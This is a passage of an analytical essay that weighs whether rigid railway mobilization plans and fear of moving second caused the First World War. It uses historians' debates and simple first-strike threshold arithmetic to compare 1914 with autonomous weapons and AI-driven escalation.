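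The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, pressed for tougher measures that winter. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, thought they might well lead to war and persuaded the Tsar to keep the conscripts in service instead. Kokovtsov lost his post early in 1914. No power ordered general mobilization in 1912, so the earlier crisis did not test the most dangerous step, but a civilian minister did refuse the generals, and the army accepted his decision.

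The French government kept firm control of its army in 1914. Joseph Joffre, the chief of staff, warned the cabinet on 31 July that each day's delay would mean losing fifteen to twenty kilometres of French territory. Ministers let him move covering troops towards the frontier, but no closer than ten kilometres, and made him wait until the following afternoon for general mobilization. They accepted part of the loss he predicted to avoid looking like the aggressor.

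Britain had no large railway deployment to manage, and on 1 August its cabinet was still undecided about entering the war. That day the cabinet refused to send an army to the continent or to let Winston Churchill, the navy minister, call up the whole fleet. Churchill called up the fleet that night with only the prime minister's silent consent, and the cabinet approved his decision the next morning.

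Austria-Hungary is the clearest case of a plan that nobody could change. Its army had 30 divisions for a war with Russia, 10 for the Balkans, and 12 more that could go to either front. Levy explains that Conrad, the chief of staff, needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight, because after that he could not easily move the 12 divisions from one front to the other. He sent them towards Serbia. When he asked on 31 July to turn them round, the railway staff told him the attempt would cause chaos. The troops travelled south as planned and later took other trains to the Russian front, where many arrived too late for the first battles.

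This was a serious mistake, but it did not cause the war. By 31 July Austria-Hungary had already attacked Serbia, and Russia had already ordered general mobilization. The timetable had given the Austro-Hungarian government a reason to slow down. Conrad wanted to put off declaring war until 12 August, when the army would be ready to invade, and it was better for him to delay choosing a front as long as possible. The foreign minister, Berchtold, insisted on 28 July to satisfy Germany and an increasingly impatient press. If the government had set its policy by the railway timetable, it would have declared war about two weeks later.

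These cases largely contradict the idea that each mobilization forced the next. Bethmann said that Russia's partial mobilization was far from meaning war. France and Germany ordered general mobilization within about an hour of each other on the afternoon of 1 August, and neither waited for news of the other's order. The one nearly automatic sequence was Russian general mobilization, then German mobilization, then the attack on Belgium and France.

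### War with their eyes open

Trachtenberg had examined that link in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990/91), which did more than any other article to turn political scientists against the timetable account. He accepted that the plans interlocked but asked whether that made them a cause of the war. He argued that if everyone understood the system, and the generals were not forcing the politicians to act, then "statesmen would be opting for war with their eyes open" when they ordered general mobilization. Blaming the mobilization plans would then make no more sense than blaming the first military operation of any other war.

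The evidence is strong that Russia's leaders knew mobilizing would probably mean war. When French and Russian generals negotiated their countries' military agreement in 1892, the French envoy told Tsar Alexander III that mobilization was a declaration of war, and the Tsar said he understood it the same way. On 25 July 1914 the British ambassador warned Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once. Bethmann, the German chancellor, also sent warnings on 26 and 29 July. Sazonov replied that the Russian army could wait at the frontier, but he had every reason to know that the German army would not.

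The evidence that Germany's civilian leaders could decide freely is stronger than the legend of the timetables suggests. On 29 July the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, asked for a proclamation of "threatening danger of war", the step before mobilization. Bethmann refused for two days, even as reports of Russian preparations came in, and gave way only after news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin on 31 July. Herwig concludes more broadly that the generals' pleas had no effect until the politicians had made up their minds.

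On 30 July, while Bethmann was urging Vienna to accept mediation, Moltke telegraphed Conrad to mobilize against Russia immediately. When Berchtold learned of both messages, he asked who was in charge in Berlin. Bethmann told Prussian ministers that day that control had been lost and the stone had begun to roll. This was a convenient claim for a chancellor who had helped cause the crisis, but he made it while he could still refuse to mobilize, and his colleagues had no reason to think he was insincere.

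Goertz and Levy point out that historians draw opposite conclusions from the tight link between Russian and German mobilization. For Trachtenberg, if Russian mobilization was bound to bring German mobilization, then the plans were only the way in which the war began. The political scientist Scott Sagan reasoned that the same link made Russia's order one of the most important decisions of the crisis, because Bethmann stopped trying to restrain Austria-Hungary once the order had gone out. Taylor named Germany's decision to mobilize as the only one that turned a small Balkan conflict into a European war. That claim fits poorly with the title of his book, *War by Timetable*, since a war that depended on one government's decision was not simply a product of the schedule.

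These writers hardly disagree about the facts of 30 and 31 July. Goertz and Levy suggest looking for turning points, decisions where leaders could fairly easily have taken another path. By that test, the last two days of July matter less than three choices leaders made before any great power had ordered general mobilization: Germany's promise of support on 5 and 6 July, Austria-Hungary's refusal of the Serbian reply, and Russia's secret preparations from 26 July.

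### How much room was left

The political scientist Jack Levy, whose study of the crisis appeared in the same year as Trachtenberg's article, agrees that leaders made real decisions but thinks they had far fewer options. He concludes that they had "some room to maneuver, but not much", and that it shrank as the crisis went on. He lists four possible outcomes: a negotiated settlement, a local war in the Balkans, a continental war, and a world war that included Britain. In his view, every great power preferred a settlement to a world war, but each took steps that made sense given its fears and information, and together those steps led to a world war.

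Levy and Trachtenberg disagree about why Bethmann tried to restrain Austria-Hungary on the night of 29 July. At about three in the morning he telegraphed Vienna that Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world war, and pressed Austria-Hungary to stop in Belgrade and negotiate. This was the most dramatic attempt anyone in Berlin made to prevent the war. Trachtenberg thinks news of Russia's partial mobilization frightened Bethmann into sending the telegram. Levy attributes it to Grey's warning, which arrived on the evening of 29 July, that Britain could not stand aside if France were involved.

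Levy went through the telegrams in order and seems to have the stronger argument. Bethmann's first message after the Russian news was still fairly calm and concerned with making Russia take the blame. His tone changed only after the British warning. If Levy is right, a clear statement from London changed Bethmann's tone when several days of Russian preparations had not, and Britain could have made such a statement informally a week earlier. Levy admits that Grey had reasons for keeping quiet, since much of the cabinet opposed going to war and firm support might have encouraged Russia to take more risks.

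Bethmann's attempt failed partly because he had so little time. Austria-Hungary had declared war the day before, and Berchtold did not want to back down in public. Grey went further on 31 July, offering to tell France and Russia that if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The message reached Berlin after the news of Russian general mobilization, when Germany was already preparing an ultimatum. Luigi Albertini, an Italian journalist who wrote a long history of the crisis in the 1940s, thought the offer was wise but came about a week too late.

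The strongest remaining argument for the timetable account is that mobilization ended negotiations that had finally begun. Trachtenberg now calls this "a powerful argument" and largely correct, but he adds that military preparations had also started the negotiations. Germany had ignored every proposal for mediation while it believed that Russia was bluffing, and it took an interest only once a great war looked likely. A slower mobilization might have given the diplomats another week, but it might also have delayed Germany's interest in negotiating by a week.

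Others put more weight on leaders' beliefs and choices. Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans had come to believe that attackers would win, just as machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence easier. A leader who believes this will see danger in any delay, even if he has complete authority over his army. Jarausch (1969), in *The illusion of limited war*, describes Chancellor Bethmann's policy as a deliberate gamble, a "calculated risk" that failed partly because Russia ordered general mobilization. This account fits the evidence better than the idea that railway mobilization left him helpless.

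Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable?*, questioned Taylor's phrase and examined the railway race of the prewar years rather than the last days of July. Railways may have helped to cause the war by making German leaders more willing to take risks, even if railway schedules did not force any minister's decision in 1914. That would help explain the leaders' choices, but it would not make them any less able to choose.

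Historians are unlikely to settle how much freedom the leaders of 1914 had. Samuel Williamson and Ernest May began a 2007 review of the scholarship with a complaint from 1929 that four fair-minded authors using the same documents had failed to agree even on the facts. Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 forum, expected that complaint to remain true forever. The title of Clark's book, *The Sleepwalkers*, adds to the confusion by suggesting that the leaders did not choose their actions, though he describes them scheming, calculating and deceiving one another throughout. They did not foresee how terrible the war would be. Trachtenberg, Levy, Herwig and Clark disagree about who deserves the blame and how hard it would have been to keep the peace, but none of them thinks that timetables took the decision away from governments.

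### Which kind of control each government lost

| Government | Could it recall its orders? | Did its leaders know what the plans entailed? | What choices had they left by 31 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | It could have halted, but it could not redirect troops bound for Serbia | Mostly, though Berchtold learned only on 6 July that an invasion needed two weeks of mobilization | It could still have stopped at Belgrade, at some cost in prestige |
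| Russia | Yes before the telegrams went out; afterwards it could hold its armies at the frontier | Ministers misjudged partial mobilization but understood the risk of the general order | Bad ones: let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia, or fight Germany |
| Germany | It could halt at the border briefly but could not turn the army east | Poorly, because the soldiers had told the civilians so little about Liège | Bad ones, because its only plan needed an immediate attack in the west |
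| France | Yes, and it held its troops back from the border | Yes, as far as the evidence goes | Bad ones: abandon Russia, or fight beside it |
| Britain | Yes | It had no continental timetable of its own | It was free to stay out, though Grey thought that would be disastrous |

Leaders in every country had better control over their orders than the timetable account implies. Leaders' ignorance of the war plans was a serious problem mainly in Germany, and to a lesser degree in Russia. By the end of July, Russia, Germany and France all faced bad options, but Russia and Germany had done much to create theirs, Germany by keeping a single war plan and Russia by deciding to back Serbia at the risk of war.

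Arguments about military AI mostly depend on leaders being unable to stop an operation in time, which is the kind of lost control for which 1914 offers the least evidence. In the flash war Scharre describes, machines on both sides would act before anyone could call them off. Leys's robot submarines, which never receive news of the ceasefire, are an even clearer example. Johnny Walker's comparison of strikes on sensors and command links with the German mobilization schedule also depends on plans that nobody can stop in time. In 1914, however, the Tsar stopped a general mobilization with a telephone call, and the Kaiser halted an invasion the same evening he decided to. Both men later let the operation go ahead, for reasons unrelated to the speed of the telegraph.

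Kissinger's remark about rivals with little room for concession assumes only that leaders have bad choices, and 1914 supports him better on that point, at least for the last days of July. The story by Price and colleagues makes the same assumption, since its leaders approve every attack because they believe waiting is worse. But bad choices don't depend on any particular machine, since leaders faced them in 1914 with steam trains and would face them in a crisis over Taiwan without AI.

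The closest parallel to flash war in 1914 is the German attack on Liège. A small group of military planners had written an early, irreversible act of war into the mobilization plan, and the politicians who would have to order mobilization did not know about it. Bethmann had been chancellor for five years when he learned of it, a day before Germany mobilized. A government could repeat that mistake if its software had permission to disable an enemy's satellites or networks at a certain alert level and nobody in the cabinet knew. Slowing the software down during a crisis would not help much, because someone would have to find the permission beforehand.

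## Whether fear of moving second caused the war

Leaders may choose war because they fear moving second, even when they could still stop the trains. This explanation assumes, as the timetable account does, that moving first brought a large advantage and that no government wanted the general war. The second assumption matters because a government that wanted war could have chosen it without that fear.

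### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Schelling set out the logic in a 1958 paper, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", eight years before he published his passage on railways. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may suspect that the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may suspect that the householder suspects it, so either may fire, believing it is self-defence.

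A simplified calculation shows when a government in that position would do better to attack. Let P be the value it puts on peace, F the value of a war it starts, and S the value of a war the other side starts. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that the other side is about to start one. Attacking brings F. Waiting brings S with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Attacking is therefore better when

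F > pS + (1 − p)P, or, rearranged, p > (P − F)/(P − S).

Suppose that P is 0, F is −60 and S is −100. The threshold is then 60/100, or 0.6. This government thinks any war is far worse than peace, but it should still attack if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. If F rises to −20, the first-move advantage, F − S, doubles from 40 to 80, and the threshold falls to 0.2. Raising F also makes war less terrible, but the threshold falls just as far if F stays at −60 and S drops to −300, which makes moving second much worse.

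Haste can lead to war in two separate ways. When weapons favor whoever fires first, a lower probability of enemy attack is enough to make a government strike first, so it may start a war without having misread anything. A government with no time to check a warning may also overestimate that probability and believe an attack is coming when it isn't.

Suppose a government in a crisis sees a 10 per cent chance of attack. Its warning system catches 90 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing is happening. If the alarm sounds, the chance of attack rises to 67 per cent, which is over the threshold of 60 per cent. If the government has time to check a second, independent system of the same quality, and that system shows nothing, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. Petrov made this kind of check when he asked the radar operators what they could see.

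The second route depends on the first. If moving first gains nothing, F equals S and the threshold is 1, so no alarm can justify an attack, however little time there is to check it. Speed alone would not lead a government that reasons this way to start a war. The calculation does not cover the case that worries Scharre, in which machines fire at each other before anyone has weighed whether to attack.

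The fear is reciprocal because p depends partly on how frightened the other side is. If each of two states has a 5 per cent risk of attacking by mistake, plus half of whatever risk it sees in the other, the two risks settle at 10 per cent. If each state adds nine-tenths of the other's risk instead of half, they settle at 50 per cent. Strong reactions to a rival's fear can therefore turn a small danger into a large one, whether the reactions come from software or from generals.

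| Situation | P | F | S | Threshold for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.6 |
| Moving first is worth more | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0.2 |
| Moving first is worth nothing | 0 | −100 | −100 | 1 |
| Peace is expected to turn out badly | −50 | −60 | −100 | 0.2 |
| War is expected to cost less, whoever starts it | 0 | −30 | −70 | 0.43 |

In the last two rows, the threshold falls even though the first-move advantage is still at its starting value of 40. Many German leaders in 1914 held one or both of the beliefs these rows describe.

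### What a few days seemed to be worth

The best evidence that leaders feared acting too late is what they said during the crisis. Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, warned that Russia could lose the war before it had drawn its sword. The minister of agriculture, Alexander Krivoshein, predicted "certain catastrophe" if Russia delayed mobilization. In Berlin, Bethmann thought that falling behind Russia would leave East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, at the mercy of Russian troops.

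Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, collected these statements and asked what a state could have gained by moving first. In his account, the incentive to move first depends on how long a state can hide its preparations, how far they shift the balance of forces, and how much territory the shift lets it take or hold. If any of the three is missing, the state has no reason to move first.

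Several governments thought they could hide their preparations. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian army was determined not to miss another mobilization. Sazonov feared that Germany could call up many of its reservists quietly, by personal notice. He also seems to have believed that Russia could conceal its own general mobilization, until the German ambassador walked into the foreign ministry on 31 July with one of the red posters announcing it.

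In practice, secret military preparations stayed secret for less than a day. Russia ordered general mobilization at six in the evening on 30 July. Germany had reliable confirmation by 11.45 the next morning and began its own preliminary measures at one that afternoon. Van Evera estimated that the opposing side usually detected secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. A state could therefore gain at most two to four days by mobilizing before a rival.

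Two to four days would be decisive only if an attacker could do a great deal in that time. Van Evera thought that what he called a cult of the offensive led Europeans to believe, wrongly, that an attacker could. The French general Ferdinand Foch even argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, Foch reasoned, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage is 10,000. His arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and he ignored that the attackers are running across open ground while the defenders lie behind cover.

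The statements about lost days should be discounted somewhat. Generals who wanted permission to mobilize had reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting, and the French cabinet made Joffre wait even after he gave it an exact figure for the loss that delay would cause. Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. Governments also gave up the initiative more than once. Russia announced its partial mobilization openly, and Germany warned both France and Russia of steps it was about to take.

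Van Evera himself concluded only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive." He based this on the Russian and French preparations and on Germany's plan for a surprise attack on Liège. If he is right, the danger came from a mistaken belief about attack and defence. Faster weapons would recreate this danger if they favoured the attacker, or if leaders thought they did, though faster defences might reduce it.

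### Sagan's exposed allies

In *1914 Revisited* (1986), Scott Sagan doubted that the preference for attack was a delusion. He pointed out that the German offensive came close to taking Paris, and blamed its failure largely on Moltke's decision to divert troops to Alsace-Lorraine. He argued that the superiority an attacker needs at a given place changes from period to period, but that no period wholly favors attackers or defenders.

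The German army did get close, but its soldiers marched further from their railheads every day while Joffre moved troops by train behind his own front. The defender's advantages therefore grew as the advance went on, which supports Van Evera at least as well as Sagan. This does not prove that the plan was bound to fail.

Sagan's argument that the powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies is harder to answer. Russia could protect Serbia only by attacking Austria-Hungary. France could help Russia only by attacking Germany, and Germany had to threaten Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. If every army had planned only to defend its own frontier, no state would have had much reason to strike early, but every exposed ally would have had to fight without help. France chose a defensive strategy in the 1930s and could then do little for Czechoslovakia or Poland.

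Sagan explained Germany's hurry by particular circumstances: Russia was slow to mobilize, Liège was open to a surprise attack, and nobody knew what Britain would do. A change in any of these could have made the plan unworkable, however fast the trains ran. Sagan was writing partly to defend American nuclear weapons aimed at Soviet forces, against people who cited 1914 as proof that offensive plans are always dangerous. His conclusion suited that purpose, but the point about allies does not depend on it. It means that states may accept a first-move advantage in order to keep a promise to an ally, and that taking the fast weapons away could weaken the promise.

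### Lieber's open eyes

Keir Lieber used newly available evidence in *The New History of World War I* (2007) to argue that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, not because they feared that their enemies would move first. In his account, they acted with their "eyes wide open" and expected a long and bloody struggle.

Bethmann refused to act before Russia ordered general mobilization, which fits the view that fear of moving second did not cause the war. A government driven by that fear would hardly have waited for its enemy to go first. But Bethmann could wait because Germany mobilized so much faster than Russia, and he had no time to spare at Liège.

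Lieber also denied that Germany had a bold blueprint for quick victory in the Schlieffen Plan. Whether it did is one of the most disputed questions in the field. *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914* describes how the American historian Terence Zuber argued from 1999 that no such plan had existed, which would help to clear Germany of blame. The German military historian Gerhard Groß replied in 2008 with an article called "There Was a Schlieffen Plan". Zuber and Lieber had similar doubts about the plan but reached opposite verdicts on Germany, so the doubts cannot settle the question of guilt. Regardless of how that dispute is resolved, the German army did invade Belgium and attack Liège within days.

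Jack Snyder, whose 1984 book *The Ideology of the Offensive* made a case close to Van Evera's, answered Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). He still held the older view in *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014). He argued that all the continental powers planned to open with an attack, mainly because they wrongly thought it was the best way to defend themselves. In his account, professional soldiers preferred decisive offensives, civilians supervised their planning too little, and each country's preparations then fed the others' fears.

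Lieber and Van Evera are partly describing different people. Lieber's claims concern German leaders, while much of Van Evera's evidence for pre-emption concerns Sazonov, Yanushkevich and Joffre, who feared that Germany would catch them unprepared. Germany could have chosen war deliberately while Russia mobilized out of fear. The warning that haste causes war would then apply fairly well to Russia but poorly to Germany, and slower armies would have calmed Russian leaders without changing the German decision.

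### Better now than later

German leaders talked constantly about time, but usually about years rather than days. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent by 1917 and was building railways towards the German border. The Kaiser wondered in June 1914 whether it would be better to attack than to wait. Bethmann doubted there was any point in planting trees on his estate outside Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Russia would crush Germany once it was ready. He said he did not want a preventive war, but if the conflict offered itself "we ought not to shirk it."

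This motive is preventive rather than pre-emptive. It lowers P in the calculation, because keeping the peace now means a worse war, or surrender, later. If P falls from 0 to −50, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.2, even though moving first is worth no more than before. A government that sees peace this way will move first on only a slight fear of attack, and if P falls below F, it will do so without any such fear.

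The distinction damages the argument from speed. German generals worried most about the railways Russia had not yet finished, and another week of talks in July 1914 would not have changed what they expected to face in 1917.

Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". The longest dispute about 1914 is over how much such remarks prove. In 1961 the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had deliberately risked a great war in pursuit of power over Europe. In a later book he traced the decision to a meeting that the Kaiser held on 8 December 1912. Moltke told the meeting that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", while Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to delay it for about eighteen months. The war began twenty months after the meeting. Fischer's critics reply that Bethmann, the chancellor, was not there and that Germany did little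 afterwards to prepare its economy for a great war.

The December crisis can also support a less sinister reading. According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), Germany had decided to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia, but drew back at the last minute when Britain threatened to intervene. Without German support, Austria-Hungary did not attack. The puzzle is why the same German leaders expected Britain to stand aside in 1914. Sagan argues that British policy really was unclear, since France and Russia could not predict it either. The German army planned for British intervention all along, but civilian leaders hoped to avoid it.

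Van Evera's *Origins of World War I, Part II*, a set of lecture notes, reduces the Fischer school to the claims that Germany wanted the war "and/or" that German actions caused it. The claim about German actions is much easier to defend. On 8 July Bethmann thought that the assassination offered Germany either a war it had a good chance of winning or a crisis that might split its enemies. He would have welcomed the split, but he was ready for the war. The claim that no government wanted the general war therefore holds up reasonably well for a world war that included Britain. It is much weaker for a continental war against France and Russia, which part of the German leadership was willing to fight and some of the generals openly preferred.

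In the 2017 H-Diplo/ISSF forum, Trachtenberg accepts that Germany had preventive reasons for war but finds similar thinking in Russia and France, so he argues that the motive cannot by itself make Germany the main culprit. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, finds it paradoxical that all the continental powers saw 1914 as a favourable year for war. If Russia was growing stronger, Germany had reason to fight early, but Russia had reason to wait. In his account, Russia and France each feared having to face Germany alone in a later crisis, and in 1914 each was sure of the other's support.

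Levy challenged Snyder's account in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (2015). The account is weakest on Russia, whose army would have been far stronger by 1917. Russia's willingness to fight beside France in 1914 does not show that it considered 1914 the best year to do so. *Guilt or Responsibility* observes that the centenary revived the whole dispute, particularly in Germany and Serbia, where the war is still of more than historical interest.

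### The short-war belief

*The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I*, an article by the American defence think tank CSBA, argues that the belief that the war would be short made it more likely in 1914, because victory seemed possible with little sacrifice. Armies had seen modern weapons used mostly by one side, against colonial peoples or in the German victory of 1870, and nobody knew what would happen when both sides had them.

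Many Germans did talk as though the war would be brief. Bethmann expected a "brief storm". The Kaiser told departing troops they would be home before the leaves fell. The Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks.

But some of the people best placed to know expected a long war. Moltke's uncle, the victor of 1870, had warned the German parliament in 1890 that the next European war might last seven years, or even thirty. Before the younger Moltke became chief of staff, he told the Kaiser to expect a long and exhausting struggle. He later decided to spare the Dutch ports in preparation for a war that would outlast the first campaign. When Lord Kitchener became Britain's war minister in August 1914, he promptly told the cabinet to plan for at least three years of war.

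These statements are more compatible than they seem. A planner can stake everything on a quick victory because he expects to lose a long war. Snyder makes this point about the British blockade, which Germany hoped to forestall by winning quickly on land. The war planners' public statements are therefore poor evidence of what they believed.

If Lieber is right that German leaders expected a long war, the short-war belief cannot explain their decision, and the preventive motive must explain more of it. If the belief was real, it made F look better. Either way, speed mattered because leaders hoped that moving quickly would let them win. O'Hanlon's warning about AI concerns the same hope of quick victory. CSBA notes that American war games cover the opening days of a great-power war in detail but cover what happens after day thirty much less. That emphasis can sustain the hope.

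### How often states really pre-empt

In his 1995 article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth", the political scientist Dan Reiter identified three pre-emptive wars among all the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. An essay for the Carnegie Council gives the same three cases and explains that such wars are rare because governments can seldom be sure whether an opponent is preparing to attack or defend, so they rarely have enough evidence to act on.

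Three may be too high a count of pre-emptive wars. China was joining a war that had already begun. The First World War did not open with a pre-emptive attack, since Austria-Hungary was in no danger of an attack from Serbia when it declared war on 28 July. Germany's decision to go to war is a more plausible example, but if Lieber is right it was not pre-emptive either, and the count falls to two. The Six-Day War is the clearest case. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long, and on the first morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Striking first gave Israel a large advantage, yet it deliberated for about three weeks before doing so.

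*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) classifies 29 per cent of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 as pre-emptive, preventive or both. That is about 23 wars, against Reiter's three, but the two counts measure different things. Lindley used existing databases and generally included any war in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The data did not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not tell whether it feared an immediate threat or a distant one. Reiter's result suggests that in most of Lindley's cases, if he classified them correctly, the attacker feared a distant threat.

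The wider theory that wars become more likely when attackers have the advantage also has only mixed support, as Fearon (1997) found in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. An advantage in moving first can still do harm without producing a recognizably pre-emptive war, because it shrinks the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains.

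Suppose two states are quarrelling over land worth 100, and a war would cost each 15. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 35 from fighting (50 minus 15). Any division that gives both at least 35 will keep the peace, which leaves 30 to bargain over. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each expects 45 from attacking first, and only 10 is left to bargain over. At 70 per cent, each expects 55, the two demands add up to 110, and no division of the land can satisfy both.

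Most first-move advantages are too small to reach that last stage, because war is so expensive. But diplomats with 10 to bargain over are more likely to fail than diplomats with 30, especially if each side is bluffing about what it would accept. Historians would blame the war on the dispute or the bluff, even though the advantage of striking first had helped cause it.

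## What railways and machine-speed systems have in common

Part of the railway account holds up despite the historians' criticism. By the end of July 1914, German leaders believed they had to act almost immediately, because their only war plan depended on a surprise attack on Liège. Whether AI could put a government in the same position depends on how closely AI resembles a railway. Much of what Gavin wrote about railways and cyber weapons also applies to AI.

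### Gavin's comparison with cyber weapons

In "The 1914 Railroad Analogy", written for a 2017 book of fourteen analogies for cyber conflict, Gavin finds four similarities between railways and cyber weapons. First, both work mainly by helping other forces. Trains mattered because they delivered soldiers and guns, and hackers can disable an air-defence network but cannot occupy a country. Second, both are civilian technologies that made countries richer, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell military preparations from ordinary business. Third, both spread with globalization, which tied countries together but did not prevent war in 1914. Fourth, both speed up events, which puts pressure on institutions that developed when events moved more slowly.

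The differences are large enough for Gavin to call the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit". Railways were visible, so intelligence officers could count the lines and estimate how many troops would arrive in a week. Cyber strength lies in software and skilled people, which outsiders can hardly measure until someone uses them. Trains could go only where there was track, while attackers can adapt a cyber operation as it proceeds. It was also clear in 1914 whose army was arriving by train, but a cyber attacker may never be identified.

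Gavin concludes that "railways did not cause World War I". He blames political conflicts, including German ambitions, France's wish to recover Alsace and Lorraine, and Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbian nationalism. New military technology mattered because it encouraged governments to gamble on a short war. The great powers also had railways during the earlier crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans, from 1905 onwards, but did not fight one another.

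That record is evidence against blaming the railways themselves, but weaker evidence against blaming the plans for using them. In 1913 Germany stopped preparing its alternative plan for a war in the east, so its leaders had fewer military choices in 1914 than in the earlier crises. With AI too, a government's rules for using a system may matter more than how fast the system runs.

### The same comparison for military AI

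Three of Gavin's similarities apply to military AI with little adjustment. Software that picks targets still needs a missile to hit them. The same kind of model can do civilian or military work, such as sorting hospital records or intelligence reports. AI also saves time, though how much depends on the task. The similarity about globalization is weaker, because almost any state could build a railway by 1914, whereas advanced AI depends on chips made mostly in Taiwan.

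The differences depend on the kind of military AI, because a weapon that returns fire by itself has little in common with a program that advises a cabinet.

| Feature | Railway mobilization in 1914 | Autonomous weapons and cyber defences | AI that advises leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Hours to detect, days to answer, about two weeks to deploy | Milliseconds in cyberspace; seconds to hours where something has to move | Seconds or minutes for the advice, then as long as leaders take |
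| Who gives the order | A monarch or cabinet | People set the rules beforehand, and software applies them to each target | A leader, perhaps relying heavily on the software |
| Can leaders recall it? | They could hold an army at the border, but could not easily send it home | Only while they are in contact with the weapon, unless it has a built-in limit | They can reject the advice, but not always undo what they did because of it |
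| Does the opponent see it? | Yes, usually within a day | It may see the weapons, but not what the software has permission to do | Almost never |
| Fixed or adaptive? | Fixed routes and schedules | Adaptive methods, but fixed permissions | Adaptive, and an update can change the advice |

Autonomous weapons therefore combine features that Gavin treats as opposites. A drone may choose its route and adapt when the enemy moves, yet follow a rule about opening fire that someone wrote two years earlier. The people who sent it cannot predict its movements as exactly as they could a train's, and they cannot predict whether the old rule will suit the crisis they are in.

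Whether anyone can recall a weapon depends partly on where its software runs. *The Politics of Speed*, a 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala for the United Nations University, compares three arrangements. Software in a central data centre is the easiest to supervise, but messages take time to travel back and forth. Software on a drone or ship reacts faster but is harder to monitor. Software built into a missile or submarine can work without outside contact, but nobody can correct an error during the mission. Armed forces have the most reason to choose this last arrangement when they expect the enemy to jam their communications, which is also when they are most likely to need to recall a weapon.

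In 1914, states could see each other's military preparations, which had mixed effects. Russia's preparations alarmed Germany, but visibility also limited what any state could gain by preparing first. It also let a government check whether its demands had been met, as Germany meant to do when it gave Russia twelve hours to demobilize.

A government cannot easily make that kind of demand about software. If one country promises to switch its drones back to human control, its rival cannot confirm this by satellite. Hidden preparations may prevent the kind of spiral that began when German intelligence noticed Russia's, since nobody reacts to what they haven't seen. But they also make a crisis much harder to calm, because rivals cannot see whether a state has backed down.

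### Fast battles and slow decisions

A fast battle is different from a fast decision to go to war, though arguments about machine speed often conflate the two. The American war against Iran in 2026 illustrates the difference. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, with AI helping to track and sort them. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. One military analysis called this a "90-second war", but the war went on for months, and nobody has linked AI to the decision to start it.

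Railways similarly shortened the time between an order to mobilize and the first big battles, but not the weeks in which Vienna prepared its ultimatum or the four years of fighting that followed.

A fast battle can still affect the decision to go to war if leaders expect to lose before they can respond. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgments, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 thinking, instead of slower reasoning. A cabinet that believes it has ten minutes to respond may therefore decide badly even if it actually has a day.

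Marwala describes a more direct route, in which two forecasting systems can raise each other's estimates of an attack even if neither side has planned one. One side's AI puts the chance of an enemy attack at 70 per cent and moves its forces into a defensive posture. The other side's AI detects the movement, classifies it as preparation for an attack and raises its own estimate. The second side's response then seems to confirm the first forecast.

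The speed of this loop depends on who can order the defensive posture. If the software can move forces by itself, the loop may repeat many times before a minister hears of it. If a minister has to approve each move, the loop runs only as fast as ministers decide, and the result is close to what Schelling described in 1966, except that a computer delivers the bad news instead of a general. Ministers would have time to question the forecast, though Russian and German leaders in 1914 also had time to question their generals.

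### One clash, two models

An invented case shows how the railway model and the flash-crash model differ. Two countries, A and B, claim the same uninhabited island. Each keeps thirty unmanned patrol boats nearby that are permitted to return fire. One night a boat from A mistakes a fishing crew's flare for a missile launch and fires on a boat from B.

In the railway model, the boats hardly matter. One sinks, and the shooting stops within a minute. The next morning, B's ministers order their mobile missiles to disperse, because A could destroy them at the two bases where they are parked. Dispersal will take two days, and A's satellites detect the movement that evening. A's generals have a plan for destroying the missiles, but it will work only while most of them are still at the bases. A's cabinet therefore has until the following night to decide, and it chooses to attack. The software has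 done nothing since the first minute, and ministers have approved every step since then.

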